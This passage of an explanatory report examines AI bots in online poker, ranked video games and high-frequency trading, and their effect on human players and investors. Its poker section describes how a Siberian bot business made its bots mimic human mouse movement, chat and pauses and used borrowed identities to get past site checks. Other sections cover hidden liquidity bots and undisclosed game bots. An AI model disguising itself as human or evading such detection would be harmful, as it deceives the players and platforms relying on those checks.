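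In both cases, the site collects 30 of every 40 big blinds that recreational players lose, or 75 from each stake of 100. It earns less only if players who lose their money faster are less likely to come back.

Recreational players are probably less likely to buy another stake if they lost the last one quickly, and even a moderate difference has a large effect. Suppose 80% buy another stake if the last one lasted 1,000 hands, but only 60% do if it lasted 500. If r is the share who return each time, the average newcomer buys 1/(1 − r) stakes, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The average newcomer then plays 1,250 hands instead of 5,000, and the site collects half as much in stakes. If the same number of newcomers arrived each week, there would eventually be only a quarter as many recreational players at the tables. Professionals and bot owners both depend on those players,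 so they would have less money to compete for.

A recreational player facing this adverse selection would struggle to notice it. Bowling and colleagues put the typical swing from luck in one hand of two-player limit hold'em at 5 big blinds. Over 1,000 hands, the typical swing grows to 5 × √1000, or about 158 big blinds. A player who loses 20 big blinds per 100 hands instead of 10 would lose only 100 more over those 1,000 hands. Luck matters even more in no-limit games.

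### The Siberian bot business

The Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel set out to find who was making the strongest commercial bots. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (2024) opens with a 2013 clash between a Russian professional who plays as "Feruell" and a boastful rival. In Bloomberg's podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*, Chellel recounts that Feruell lost about $20,000 over a few hundred hands and suspected he was playing a bot. A few hundred hands are too few to tell a bot from a lucky opponent.

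Chellel's search led to a group of former students from Omsk, in Siberia, whose business became known as Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. They first made money by playing poker themselves, then wrote a program to play for them. It beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and Alberta in computer poker competitions. The group ran the program with a few friends at first, and later let partners use it for a share of their winnings.

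According to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, partners in these franchises typically rented office space and computers and hired staff to run the bots. They also needed hundreds of real people to open accounts and show identity documents if a site asked for them. BF Corp. supplied different versions of the program for different games and stakes, and at one point was making about $10 million a year from selling access.

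By 2015, sites were using software to find bots. BF Corp. hired programmers to make its bots move the mouse, chat and pause like people. The borrowed identities also weakened identity checks, one of the sites' main safeguards, because a check confirms who opened an account but not who is playing on it.

BF Corp. later gave up the franchises and sold its software to anyone who wanted it. In 2020 it also moved into online poker clubs, private groups that run their own games.

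### Why a site might keep some bots

Chellel said in *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024) that some clubs and websites invited bots to play. People who log on and see empty tables tend to leave, and at quiet hours there may be too few people to start a game. *Liquidity bots* fill the empty seats. The founders of BF Corp. set up another company, Deeplay, to sell bots to poker sites.

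Chellel named no sites or clubs in either interview, so it is hard to judge how common this is. He singled out the private clubs, which suggests that large sites do it less.

Even a liquidity bot that makes no profit takes money from the other players. In the example above, the fee averages 5 big blinds per seat for every 100 hands, so a bot that breaks even has to win 5 big blinds from the others to cover its share. To leave them no worse off, it would have to lose 5 big blinds per 100 hands. A site that owned the bot could afford this loss because it would get the money back as fees, but it would still be deceiving customers who thought they were playing people.

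Partypoker, a large poker site, has argued that it has no reason to rig the cards because it makes the same money whoever wins, according to *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* (2024). By that argument, the site also makes the same money when a bot wins. Chellel similarly told Ryssdal and colleagues that every account makes money for the site, so there is little commercial reason to exclude all the bots.

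Sites have a reason to exclude some bots. Chellel thinks they began using detection software because customers were complaining about bots and threatening the business. In the example, a site eventually loses half its income from each newcomer. But that loss builds up slowly, and a manager who needs full tables tonight may give it little weight.

### Closing accounts and refunding players

Some sites publish figures on the bots they catch. By April 2019 partypoker had closed 277 bot accounts and redistributed $735,000 to its players, according to Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019). Former professionals had taught its fraud team to recognise suspicious patterns of play. 888poker (2024) reported that it had blocked 161 accounts in 2023 for using bots or real-time advice. It returned $362,893 to 4,068 players, an average of about $89 each, and had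 refunded more than $1.2 million since 2021.

Both sites returned between $2,000 and $3,000 for each account they closed. That seems low when a single supplier of bots made $10 million in a year. Many bots may play for small stakes, and the sites may catch some of them early. According to GGB News' *PartyPoker Closes 94 'Bot' Accounts*, partypoker also pays refunds out of the money it seizes, so a bot owner who withdraws winnings regularly will leave little for the players who lost to the bot.

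Partypoker took about $144,000 and €34,000 from that group of 94 accounts. A later round brought in only $13,976 and €1,490, according to GGB News' *Partypoker Continues Bot Crackdown*. Fewer bots may have been playing by then, or their owners may have become better at hiding them or quicker to empty the accounts. The site promised monthly updates on its closures, but readers can't tell from those how many bots it missed.

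Players find some of the bots themselves, and their reports led to 15 of partypoker's seizures. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a member of the poker forum Two Plus Two who identified more than 130 suspected bots on WPT Global over four months. WPT Global eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated money. It paid him about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500, and did not refund his losses. In Hirschman's terms, he chose voice over exit, and the site gave other players little reason to do the same.

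Players' lists of suspected bots can also be wrong. Americas Cardroom said it had reviewed all 368 players named in one report and cleared more than half, according to a blog by the poker-app maker Pokerrrr, but the site was judging a complaint about its own security. Chris Moneymaker, who won poker's main world championship event in 2003, offered $100,000 and a job to the first person whose bot could play 5,000 hands on the site without getting caught. The offer might tempt a hobbyist, but someone with a profitable bot has little reason to reveal it.

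### Banning advice and other software

A person can also click the buttons while a program suggests what to do. Poker sites call this *real-time assistance*. It is probably harder to detect than a bot because a person is moving the mouse and chatting.

GGPoker, another large site, forbids any outside help with decisions during play. The rule covers printed and digital charts, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* (2025), and the site can permanently ban players who break it and confiscate their funds. Players may still study with software between games.

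The makers of study software can help enforce this rule. GTO Wizard, a popular study tool, helped GGPoker identify people who seemed to be consulting it during live games. GGPoker had banned 31 accounts by March 2025, according to *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters*. The method depends on the software maker's cooperation, so it cannot catch someone who uses a private program.

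Some live venues now turn away people who have cheated online. Ali Imsirovic, a leading professional, admitted in 2023 to playing on multiple accounts and said that GGPoker had seized $320,000 from him. Card Player reports that a Houston poker room later refunded his entry to a $1,500 tournament and banned him. A live ban is a serious penalty for a well-known professional, but it would do little to deter someone who runs bots anonymously.

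GGPoker set 1 December 2026 as the start of a much broader ban on all third-party poker software. The ban includes *HUDs*, which display statistics about each opponent during play (Miller, 2026, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives with no regulated US poker*). Programs that only arrange windows on the screen are exempt. Players who ignore warnings risk suspension or exclusion, according to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026).

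Human cheating led to this ban. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that attackers used third-party software to view the screens of about 30 high-stakes players, including their private cards. One victim said he lost $60,000 in 15 minutes. One site banned a suspicious account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the cheated players. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reports that Americas Cardroom refused to give refunds and that total losses may have reached $4 million.

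Two of GGPoker's new security measures could also affect bots. One blocks screenshots, recordings and remote viewing of its tables, so a bot that reads its cards from a screenshot would need another way to see them. The other checks for unusually high win rates, which is an imprecise test because luck affects results so much. With a typical swing of 5 big blinds per hand, about 1 in 44 honest players who break even in the long run would win at least 10 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. A bot designed to win only 3 big blinds per 100 hands would not have an unusually high win rate.

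Sites could also withdraw two-player tables, the only ones where a near-perfect strategy is guaranteed not to lose much on average. But Pluribus's success suggests that bot owners could move to six-player tables. Organisers of live events have an easier task, because they can see who is making the decisions and keep phones and laptops away from the final table.

### Are people leaving online poker?

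The host of Bloomberg's podcast said players were leaving "in droves", but gave no figures. Chellel told Ryssdal and colleagues that data showed newcomers quickly gave up because they lost so often, but he did not say whose data. Moneymaker told Chellel the game might not exist in a few years unless the industry got bots under control.

People may not play for long against a machine they cannot beat. Only 7,878 of the 39,564 usernames that played Cepheus completed even one match of 100 hands, while 821 regular visitors played about half of all hands. But Cepheus was openly a machine on a research website, and many visitors were presumably curious, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who play for money against opponents they believe are human.

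Counts of players at online tables could be misleading too, because they include undetected bots. A fall in traffic would be a sign of trouble, but traffic could hold steady while people left if bots took their seats.

Live tournaments avoid this problem. The best known is the Main Event of the World Series of Poker (WSOP) in Las Vegas, which costs $10,000 to enter. It typically had 6,500 to 8,000 players between 2006 and 2022 (Sofen, 2026, *WSOP Main Event Registration Closes; How Big Did it Get?*). *Why Did the WSOP Main Event Not Reach 10,000 Entrants?* (Lux, 2026) gives the recent figures.

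| Year | Entries | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,663 | |
| 2023 | 10,043 | +15.9% |
| 2024 | 10,112 | +0.7% |
| 2025 | 9,735 | −3.7% |
| 2026 | 9,208 | −5.4% |

Poker as a whole has not collapsed. Seven years after Pluribus, more people enter the Main Event than in any year before 2023. *Daisuke Ogita Captures Event #72* (Barredo, 2026) reports that the $1,000 Mini Main Event, a cheaper tournament at the same festival, drew 12,560 entries in 2026, more than the year before.

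The rise is consistent with people moving from online games to live ones, but it is not strong evidence of it. Few people who used to play for small stakes at home would switch to a $10,000 tournament in Las Vegas. Main Event entries then fell by 9% between 2024 and 2026, while bots were still a problem online. Lux suggests travel costs, political tensions and the football World Cup as reasons for the fall, and reports that several other live tournaments shrank in early 2026.

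Online poker also brings people into live poker. Moneymaker, an unknown accountant, qualified for the 2003 Main Event online, and his victory helped start the poker boom. If bots emptied the online sites, fewer people might learn the game and enter live tournaments. Bots could therefore raise or lower live attendance, so it is a poor test of whether bots drive people out of online games.

Regulation, rather than bots, could explain any decline in online poker, especially in the United States. In 2011 federal prosecutors brought a case against PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker, Absolute Poker and others. Absolute Poker's US customers could not withdraw their money afterwards, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Compensation Program For Absolute Poker Victim Players*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Prosecutors also alleged that Full Tilt did not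 have the money it owed to players, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. PokerStars, et al*. These events gave Americans good reasons to stop playing online several years before the date Bloomberg gives for the spread of unbeatable bots.

Licensing still divides the American market. Thompson (2026), in *GGPoker holds no US supplier approval while WSOP Online's four-state pool runs*, reports that WSOP Online shares players across only four states. GGPoker, whose owner controls the WSOP brand, has no supplier approval in any regulated US poker market. Low traffic in a small, closed pool may have nothing to do with bots.

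Higher fees and better human opponents can also make recreational players lose faster. In the example without bots, if the site raised its fee from 30 to 40 big blinds per 100 hands, each recreational player would lose 12.5 big blinds per 100 hands, and a stake of 100 big blinds would last 800 hands. The result would be the same if the fee stayed at 30 and study software helped the two professionals win 10 each instead of 5. A newcomer who gives up after either change has had much the same experience as one who lost to bots.

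Poker sites could separate these causes better than outsiders can. When 888poker refunded 4,068 people in 2023, it knew which customers had lost money to accounts it later blocked. It could compare these customers with others who had joined at the same time, played for the same stakes and lost similar amounts to people, to see how long each group kept playing. If those who met bots left no sooner, the speed of their losses would matter more than who won the money. The site would have to make the comparison before sending the refunds, because getting money back, or learning that an opponent was a bot, might change who stays.

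## Video games: AI opponents in public matches and ranked play

In 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind let people volunteer to play against very strong programs, and thousands of teams accepted OpenAI's offer. Since late 2022, Rocket League players have faced strong bots without agreeing to, and some of the best professionals have stopped playing ranked matches because of them. In ranked play, a game's servers pair people of similar strength and adjust their ratings, which many games call matchmaking ratings (MMR), after each match, much as the Elo system does in chess.

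### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. The program OpenAI Five controlled a whole team. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, in a version of Dota with 17 of the usual 117 heroes.

Five days later OpenAI opened the program to the public for a four-day event called Arena, to find out whether people could discover a reliable way to beat it (OpenAI, 2019). Anyone could register to play against it or alongside it, and everyone knew it was a machine.

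| Result of competitive games | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five won a completed game | 4,075 | 56% |
| The human team abandoned the game | 3,140 | 43% |
| The human team won | 42 | 0.6% |
| Total | 7,257 | |

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the program a win rate of 99.4%, counting abandoned games as wins. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%.

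The 43% may partly reflect how quickly people give up against a machine they cannot beat. Berner and colleagues report that people often left when they were losing, and sometimes right after the draft, in which the teams choose their heroes. But a few left for technical or personal reasons, and there is no matching figure for how often the same people abandon games against other people. A team that left after a bad draft may also have started a new game immediately, which is a sensible way to try to win.

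A team that abandons one game has not necessarily given up on the opponent. The 3,193 teams played an average of 2.3 games each, so at least some of them came back after losing. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, people spent an average of two and a half hours with the program, and one person spent nearly 30 hours. Humans first won after 459 games, and one team eventually won ten games. When almost nobody can win, a single victory is something to boast about. Players also worked together to list the program's weaknesses.

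GamesBeat reports 42,729 Arena games in total, which implies that people played alongside the program in about five games out of six. Many may have preferred playing with it to playing against it, though cooperative games may also have been easier to arrange because they did not need five people on one team. Sheever, a Dota presenter who had tried the cooperative mode earlier, liked that a computer teammate had sacrificed its hero for hers. "He believed in me," she said, adding that human teammates seldom did.

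Arena was free, new and open only for a weekend. People were willing to queue to play a famous machine that would probably beat them, but the event was too short to show how many would still have been playing a year later.

### AlphaStar and Sophy

DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar less openly. In July 2019, AlphaStar began playing StarCraft II, a war game usually for two players, on the game's European ladder, where people compete for rating points. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* said that AlphaStar would face only players who had opted in, and that they could opt out at any time. These players might meet it in an ordinary ranked match, but nobody would tell them which match it was. A win or loss affected their rating as usual.

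DeepMind kept AlphaStar anonymous so that opponents would play their usual mix of strategies. Against a known machine, they might have tried odd tactics to confuse it, as people did in Arena. After consulting professional players, DeepMind also limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once. Without a speed limit, a program could win by giving orders faster than human hands can.

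Players knew that the ladder contained a machine and had agreed to play it, but they could not tell when they had faced it. One joked on Twitter that he could now write off all his losses as "probably AlphaStar", in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. Such doubt is damaging when it concerns hidden cheats, but here it was mostly harmless because anyone who disliked it could opt out with one click. Opting out also did not cause the trouble it had caused in American chess tournaments, because an online ladder has far more opponents to choose from than a weekend tournament.

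Racing games have long included computer drivers, and players have mostly complained that these drivers are too crude. Their cars followed a line that a designer had drawn around the track and left it only when somebody hit them. Top Gear's *Artificial intelligence might doom us, but it's making racing games better* (2023) welcomes opponents that learn to drive, including Sophy, Sony's program for Gran Turismo 7. A computer driver in an offline race takes no rating points from anyone, so a stronger one can make the race more interesting.

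### Nexto in Rocket League

Rocket League, developed by Epic Games' subsidiary Psyonix, is football played with rocket-powered cars. Hobbyists built Nexto, a bot that learned the game through long hours of simulated play, with rewards for useful results such as moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. They meant it for offline practice and contests between bots, but in late 2022 other people began using it in ranked matches.

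Players soon posted videos of an opponent that rarely left the ground but balanced the ball on its roof almost perfectly. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* passed on a tip that the bot was poor at kickoffs. Reed Wilen, a leading professional, also faced a suspicious opponent with the same playing style, according to Gizmodo's *Machine Learning AI Has Beat Chess*.

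An unusual playing style is weak proof that a player is a bot. *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* describes how the YouTuber SunlessKhan imitated Nexto in ranked matches to see how hard it was to tell the bot from a very good player. Players who had spent years learning to dribble could now expect opponents to report them as bots.

Psyonix at first described the bot users as "a small number of players". In January 2023 it banned a batch of accounts that it said should include the vast majority of those that had used bots so far. It also added "cheating" as a reason for reporting a player, according to PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace*. In a statement posted by an employee as Psyonix_Devin, the company declared "zero tolerance" for bots in online play and promised more anti-cheat features, the main one of which took more than three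 years to arrive.

The bans removed accounts but could not stop people from building better bots. Aech, who helped develop Nexto's training software, had told players to expect that. Marsh reports in *Vatira calls for action* that by spring 2026 the bots could also perform difficult tricks in the air. Most of the bots were in the top two ranks, which hold about 1% of players.

Under a rating system, a bot that nearly always wins climbs the rankings until it meets opponents of its own strength, and only the best players come close to that level. Most people therefore seldom faced bots for long, while professionals kept being matched against them when they tried to practise.

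Axel Touret, a star professional who plays as Vatira, said in November 2025 that "Rocket League is dead", and in spring 2026 he called the situation "dire". According to Insider Gaming's *Vatira Pleads for Rocket League Bot Fixes After Epic Games Layoffs*, he said that professionals had set up private servers on Discord, a chat service, to arrange matches among themselves, but that their playing time had still fallen by half or more. He also thought the general level of skill was declining.

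In Hirschman's terms, Touret used voice and exit together. He left ranked play but not the game, which is how he earns his living. He found the private matches complicated to manage, and they could not bring together players from around the world. They are presumably least useful to talented newcomers whom nobody in the group knows yet.

Besides bots, Touret complained about cheaters who flooded opponents' internet connections with traffic until the opponents dropped out of the match and lost. His figures for lost practice cover both problems and are one player's estimate.

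Psyonix still relied partly on people to find the bots. Professionals posted clips on a Discord server, where staff reviewed them and banned accounts. Marsh reports that Epic's layoff of 1,000 employees affected both people doing this work. Epic then promised to add more staff to the server.

Other games have started to take similar measures. In October 2026, the makers of the fighting game Brawlhalla announced permanent bans for bot users, according to GamerHeadlines' *Brawlhalla Anti-Cheat Update* (2026). In November, the basketball game NBA 2K27 began banning people for AI-assisted cheats that work from the image on the screen (Kicevski, *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats*, 2026).

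### Compulsory anti-cheat software

On 28 April 2026, Psyonix began requiring everyone who plays Rocket League online on a PC to run Easy Anti-Cheat. The program checks for altered game files, unauthorised software and suspicious behaviour while the game is running, and is meant to detect banned players who return.

If the software detects a violation during a match, it cancels the match and nobody's rating changes, according to the game's official site (Rocket League, 2026). Unlike Chess.com's refunds, this protects honest players only if the software detects the violation before the match ends.

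The early evidence is encouraging but imprecise. In *What Easy Anti-Cheat Means for Rocket League*, a post on the esports team Dignitas's website, B3N (2026) reported on 7 June that bots had become much less frequent in matches around and above a rating of 2000, and that suspicious accounts were disappearing faster. The post includes no counts, and B3N thought it was too soon to call the software a complete success. Before its launch, one player quoted by Insider Gaming had claimed that the bots could already get past it.

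Even a large drop in the number of bots would be hard to attribute to Easy Anti-Cheat alone, because Psyonix was also banning bot accounts more often and promised a much more accurate way of detecting them in the same quarter.

A regularly published cheating rate would make progress against cheating easier to judge. Electronic Arts publishes one for the shooting game Battlefield 6, called the Match Infection Rate, which measures the share of matches affected by cheats of any kind. It peaked at 5.74% in mid-July 2026 and ended the month at 4.76%, or about one match in 21, according to *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate* (Kicevski, 2026).

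Such a rate can be high even when cheats are rare. If a share p of players cheat, and the game puts n players into each match at random, then

share of matches with at least one cheat = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 4.76% of 64-player matches contain a cheat, only about one player in 1,300 is cheating. At the same rate of cheating, only 0.3% of four-player matches would contain one. Rocket League's small teams should therefore protect most of its players, but they do not protect professionals, because the rating system does not distribute bots at random.

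### What monitoring costs honest players

The most visible loss was BakkesMod, a free modification that volunteers had developed for nearly ten years. Players used it to practice and to see extra information such as their exact rating. Easy Anti-Cheat blocks modifications during online play, and BakkesMod's developers announced the day Easy Anti-Cheat went live that they were ending active development, according to *Rocket League Updates After EAC*. BakkesMod still works offline but will gradually break as the game changes.

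Psyonix partly made up for the loss of modifications in online matches by building several popular features into the game, including the rating display. It also gave tournament organisers an official way to get live statistics for their broadcasts. Players can still switch off the anti-cheat software to use modifications in training or other offline play, but must switch it back on for online matches, including private ones, according to Epic Games' *Easy Anti-Cheat is now available in Rocket League* (2026).

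A less visible drawback of anti-cheat software is its access to the player's computer. Part of Easy Anti-Cheat runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and every other program. This helps it find cheats that hide from ordinary software, but a flaw at that level can also do more harm. B3N reports that in December 2025 researchers found a vulnerability in Easy Anti-Cheat with a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. The developers fixed it, and unlike some rival products, the software does not run all the time. Players still have to trust a company with far more access than a football game would otherwise need.

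Some people also had trouble starting the game. Epic Games' *Why am I experiencing crashes, latency and launch issues* acknowledged all three problems after the update. Nearly six months later, on 20 October 2026, Rocket League's (2026) list of known issues still included controllers that stopped working on a PC when the anti-cheat software was on. For owners of those controllers, a measure against bots has made online play worse.

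These burdens fall on every PC player, although the bots mainly troubled the top 1%. Chess.com limits its camera surveillance to prize events, and Psyonix could in principle have required Easy Anti-Cheat only above a certain rank. But a bot has to climb through the lower ranks first, beating ordinary players on the way, and the same person can start again with a new account after each ban. Requiring the software at every rank catches some bots earlier. It is much less clear that this is worth it for someone who plays casually and has never met a bot.

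### Do people quit after meeting cheats?

In a 2025 survey, 42% of players had considered quitting games over cheats and 55% had cut their spending, according to PocketGamer.biz's *PlaySafe ID report* (2025). PlaySafe ID sells identity checks for players, so it benefits from alarming answers. PlaySafe ID's *Gaming's Cheating Crisis Report 2025* (2025) listed considering quitting and actually quitting as separate answers, and people often consider leaving a game without doing it.

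Records of player behaviour are better evidence, although most studies that use them are not about bots. One study, summarised by Alsup (2024) in *Punishment for online gamers who exploit bugs critical for ongoing game success*, followed more than 92,000 players of a game in which some people twice exploited a software bug to get valuable items cheaply. After both incidents, honest players logged on less often, played for less time and spent less money. They cut back more after the first, when the company punished nobody, than after the second, when it punished the exploiters.

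This supports the professionals' demand for visible action against bots, but the two incidents may have differed in other ways. The players had also already been through one scandal when the second happened.

Liu, Tang and Williams (2025), in *Sympathy for the Devil*, combined a survey of 1,217 World of Tanks players with five months of their game records. Players who reported others more often for disruptive behaviour tended to play less over time, which the researchers attribute to feeling discriminated against and losing a sense of community. Reasons for a report included bot-like play, abusive chat, offensive names and unsporting conduct. Because the study counted all reports together, it cannot show whether bots drove anyone away. Players who were already tired of the game may also have reported others more often.

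*Match experiences affect interest* examined about six million matches of the mobile game Everybody's Marble, played by more than 262,000 people over 42 days, and found that both matchmaking and match results affected whether players quit. It compared each player's behaviour at different times, so lasting differences between players, such as patience, could not produce the result. It also adjusted for changes that affected everyone on the same day. If the finding is right, an unbeatable opponent could drive players away even if they never suspected it was a machine.

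Some victims of cheating start to cheat instead of leaving. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) examined more than a million matches of a shooting game. Cheaters made only 0.46% of the kills, though they killed others almost five times as often as others killed them. Players who had repeatedly seen cheaters kill others and had also repeatedly been killed by cheaters were more likely to start cheating than chance would predict. The study found no such link for either experience alone. It shows only an association, but the finding fits the case of the titled chess player who used an engine because he was sure that others did.

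The clearest figures on hidden bots come from PUBG: Battlegrounds, a game in which many players fight until one person or team is left. Beginners had been leaving because stronger players eliminated them early. In 2020, the developers added weak bots that were meant to lose and were hard to tell from people. In *Fake it until they make it* (George Mason University, 2026), Zhechao Yang and two colleagues followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020 and compared those who met the bots with those who did not.

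| Change among players who met the bots | Games | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| All play | +16.7% | +49.3% |
| Play with friends | +8.8% | +27.7% |

Playing time rose much more than the number of games, which implies that games lasted about 28% longer on average. This is consistent with beginners surviving longer. Players at every level took part more, but the effect was strongest among novices, according to the published paper, *Interlopers or Catalysts*. Yang attributes the benefit to skilled players to more beginners staying long enough to become worthwhile opponents.

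People will evidently play more of a game full of hidden bots if the bots make it easier to win. PUBG's developers announced that they were adding bots, so players knew the game had them but could not easily tell which opponents they were. Yang thinks this uncertainty is part of why the bots worked, because beating an obvious bot feels like less of an achievement. The company therefore has a reason to keep its bots convincing. A poker site that fills empty seats with bots has a similar reason, although PUBG's bots do not win money from players.

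## Financial markets: slower traders and high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms, unlike bots in poker and ranked video games, don't need to pass as human, because stock trading is almost entirely electronic and everyone knows that fast programs take part. They react to news in millionths of a second and make some of their profit by trading at prices that slower traders have not yet had time to change. Each investor loses very little this way, but the losses may total billions of dollars a year. Much trading has moved off the public exchanges, partly for this reason, and a few exchanges have deliberately slowed down trading.

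### How a fast trader picks off an old price

A *market maker* is a trader who posts one price for buying a share and a slightly higher one for selling it. These prices are *quotes*, and the gap between them is the *spread*. Trading at a quote costs an investor about half the spread, compared with trading at the midpoint between the two prices.

Suppose a share is worth $100.00 and a market maker offers to sell at $100.01. News then raises the share's value to $100.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, but it stands until the cancellation reaches the exchange. If a faster trader's order arrives first, that trader buys at $100.01 and makes 4 cents. Traders call this *sniping* or *latency arbitrage*, latency being the delay between an event and the response to it.

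The news that starts a race is often a price change in another market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, give the example of a contract in Chicago that tracks the S&P 500 share index. When its price jumps, traders race to trade against outdated quotes for every closely related investment around the world. US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can start a race on all the others.

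A market maker who is as fast as everyone else still loses most of these races. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If six equally fast firms see the news at the same moment, the one with the old quote sends a cancellation and the other five send orders to buy. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker loses five times out of six, even though all six firms have the same information.

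Market makers have to recover these losses from the other people they trade with. Let p be the share of trades that come from snipers, J the price jump before each of those trades, and s the half-spread. The market maker earns s on every trade but loses J on the sniped ones, so the average profit is s − p × J. The break-even half-spread is therefore

s = p × J

If 10% of trades come from snipers and the typical jump is 5 cents, the market maker needs a half-spread of 0.5 cents to break even. Out of 100 trades of one share each, it earns a total of 45 cents on the 90 ordinary trades and loses 4.5 cents on each of the ten sniped trades, for a total loss of 45 cents. Every investor pays the half-cent, including those who trade only once a year.

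This is a form of adverse selection, and like Akerlof's market for used cars, it can reinforce itself. If the wider spread discourages 30 of the 90 ordinary trades while the snipers still make ten, the snipers' share rises to one in seven and the break-even half-spread to 0.71 cents. The spiral is unlikely to drive all ordinary traders out of a stock market, though, because someone who needs to sell shares to buy a house will accept losing a cent on each.

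### What the races cost

Sniping is hard to measure because standard market data show quotes and trades but not the orders that arrived too late and failed. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, which could require the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message, including those for failed orders. The data covered the 350 largest listed UK companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015.

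Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it first.

These races accounted for 22% of trading volume in the largest companies. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of them when measured one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were sniped, so on balance money flowed to them from everyone else. They also often sniped each other.

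Race profits totalled 0.53 *basis points* (hundredths of one percent) of all trading outside the races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. This figure corresponds to the half-spread in the formula above because it divides the snipers' gains among the ordinary trades. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in all, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating sniping would cut that cost by 17%. Extending the London results to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year in race profits.

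The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015, and trading firms have bought faster equipment since then. The results also depend on what counts as a race. If messages can be up to three thousandths of a second apart, races make up 44% of volume instead of 22%.

In the London data, sniping is common and a few firms dominate it, but an ordinary investor would not notice the cost. These findings don't fit well with either Michael Lewis's claim in *Flash Boys* that "the market is rigged" or a high-frequency trading lobbyist's claim that widespread latency arbitrage is "a myth". A recreational poker player who meets bots has a much stronger reason to leave than an ordinary investor does, because the player can lose a whole stake in half the usual time.

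The figures also leave out what the firms spend on speed. Zhu's *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System* describes how Spread Networks laid a $300 million fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York to save three thousandths of a second. Faster microwave links had overtaken the cable by the time it was finished, and the company later sold for $131 million. Trading firms benefit from being faster than their rivals, but investors gain almost nothing from getting a price three thousandths of a second sooner.

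### Automation also made trading cheaper

Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human intermediaries with computers lowered the cost of trading overall. Most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Zhu cites research by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that algorithmic trading significantly narrowed spreads.

Many high-frequency firms are market makers. A program that can update its quotes quickly is less likely to be sniped, so it can offer a smaller spread. In *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that fast traders typically help other investors when they post quotes and can harm them when they snipe.

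Replacing human traders with programs seems to have saved investors far more than making fast programs slightly faster. A few traders use microwave links between Chicago and New York, which rain can disrupt. Shkilko and Sokolov found that spreads narrowed when the links failed, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde. When two exchanges owned by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) moved to a faster computer system, Zhu found no significant improvement in trading costs or in how quickly prices reflected news.

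### Leaving the exchanges

Human intermediaries were the first to leave the market. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors, in pits and at desks handled the large majority of trades. Because customers could get the same service from a computer at a lower cost, floor traders had less choice about leaving than Lee Sedol, who could still have competed against other Go players when he chose to retire.

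Pension funds and other institutions can use *dark pools*, private trading venues that do not display orders before executing them. A fund that wants to sell a million shares has good reason to hide its order, because a fast trader who detects it can sell first. Orders from individuals often go to *wholesalers*, firms that fill retail brokers' orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange.

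| Period | Share of US stock volume traded off the exchanges |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 40.6% |
| 2025 | 50.6% |
| March 2026 | 46.5% |
| April 2026 | 48.9% |
| July 2026 | 50.1% |

The 2019 figure comes from Zhu, the record 2025 figure from Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, the March and April 2026 figures from Virtu (2026), and the July figure from Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). In January 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Enters Darker Age With Most Stock Trading Hidden* (2025) reported that most stock trading was consistently taking place off the exchanges for the first time on record. Some trading returned to the exchanges in early 2026, but the off-exchange share was back above half by July.

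Much of this movement has little to do with sniping. According to MEMX's *Year in Review*, wholesalers' share of US volume rose from 28% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, and they were the main reason off-exchange trading grew. MEMX, an exchange operator, links the surge in retail trading partly to brokers' abolition of commissions in 2019. Individuals seldom choose where their orders go, because their brokers decide. They may still be trading with fast machines, since Virtu, one of the large wholesalers, is also a high-frequency trading firm.

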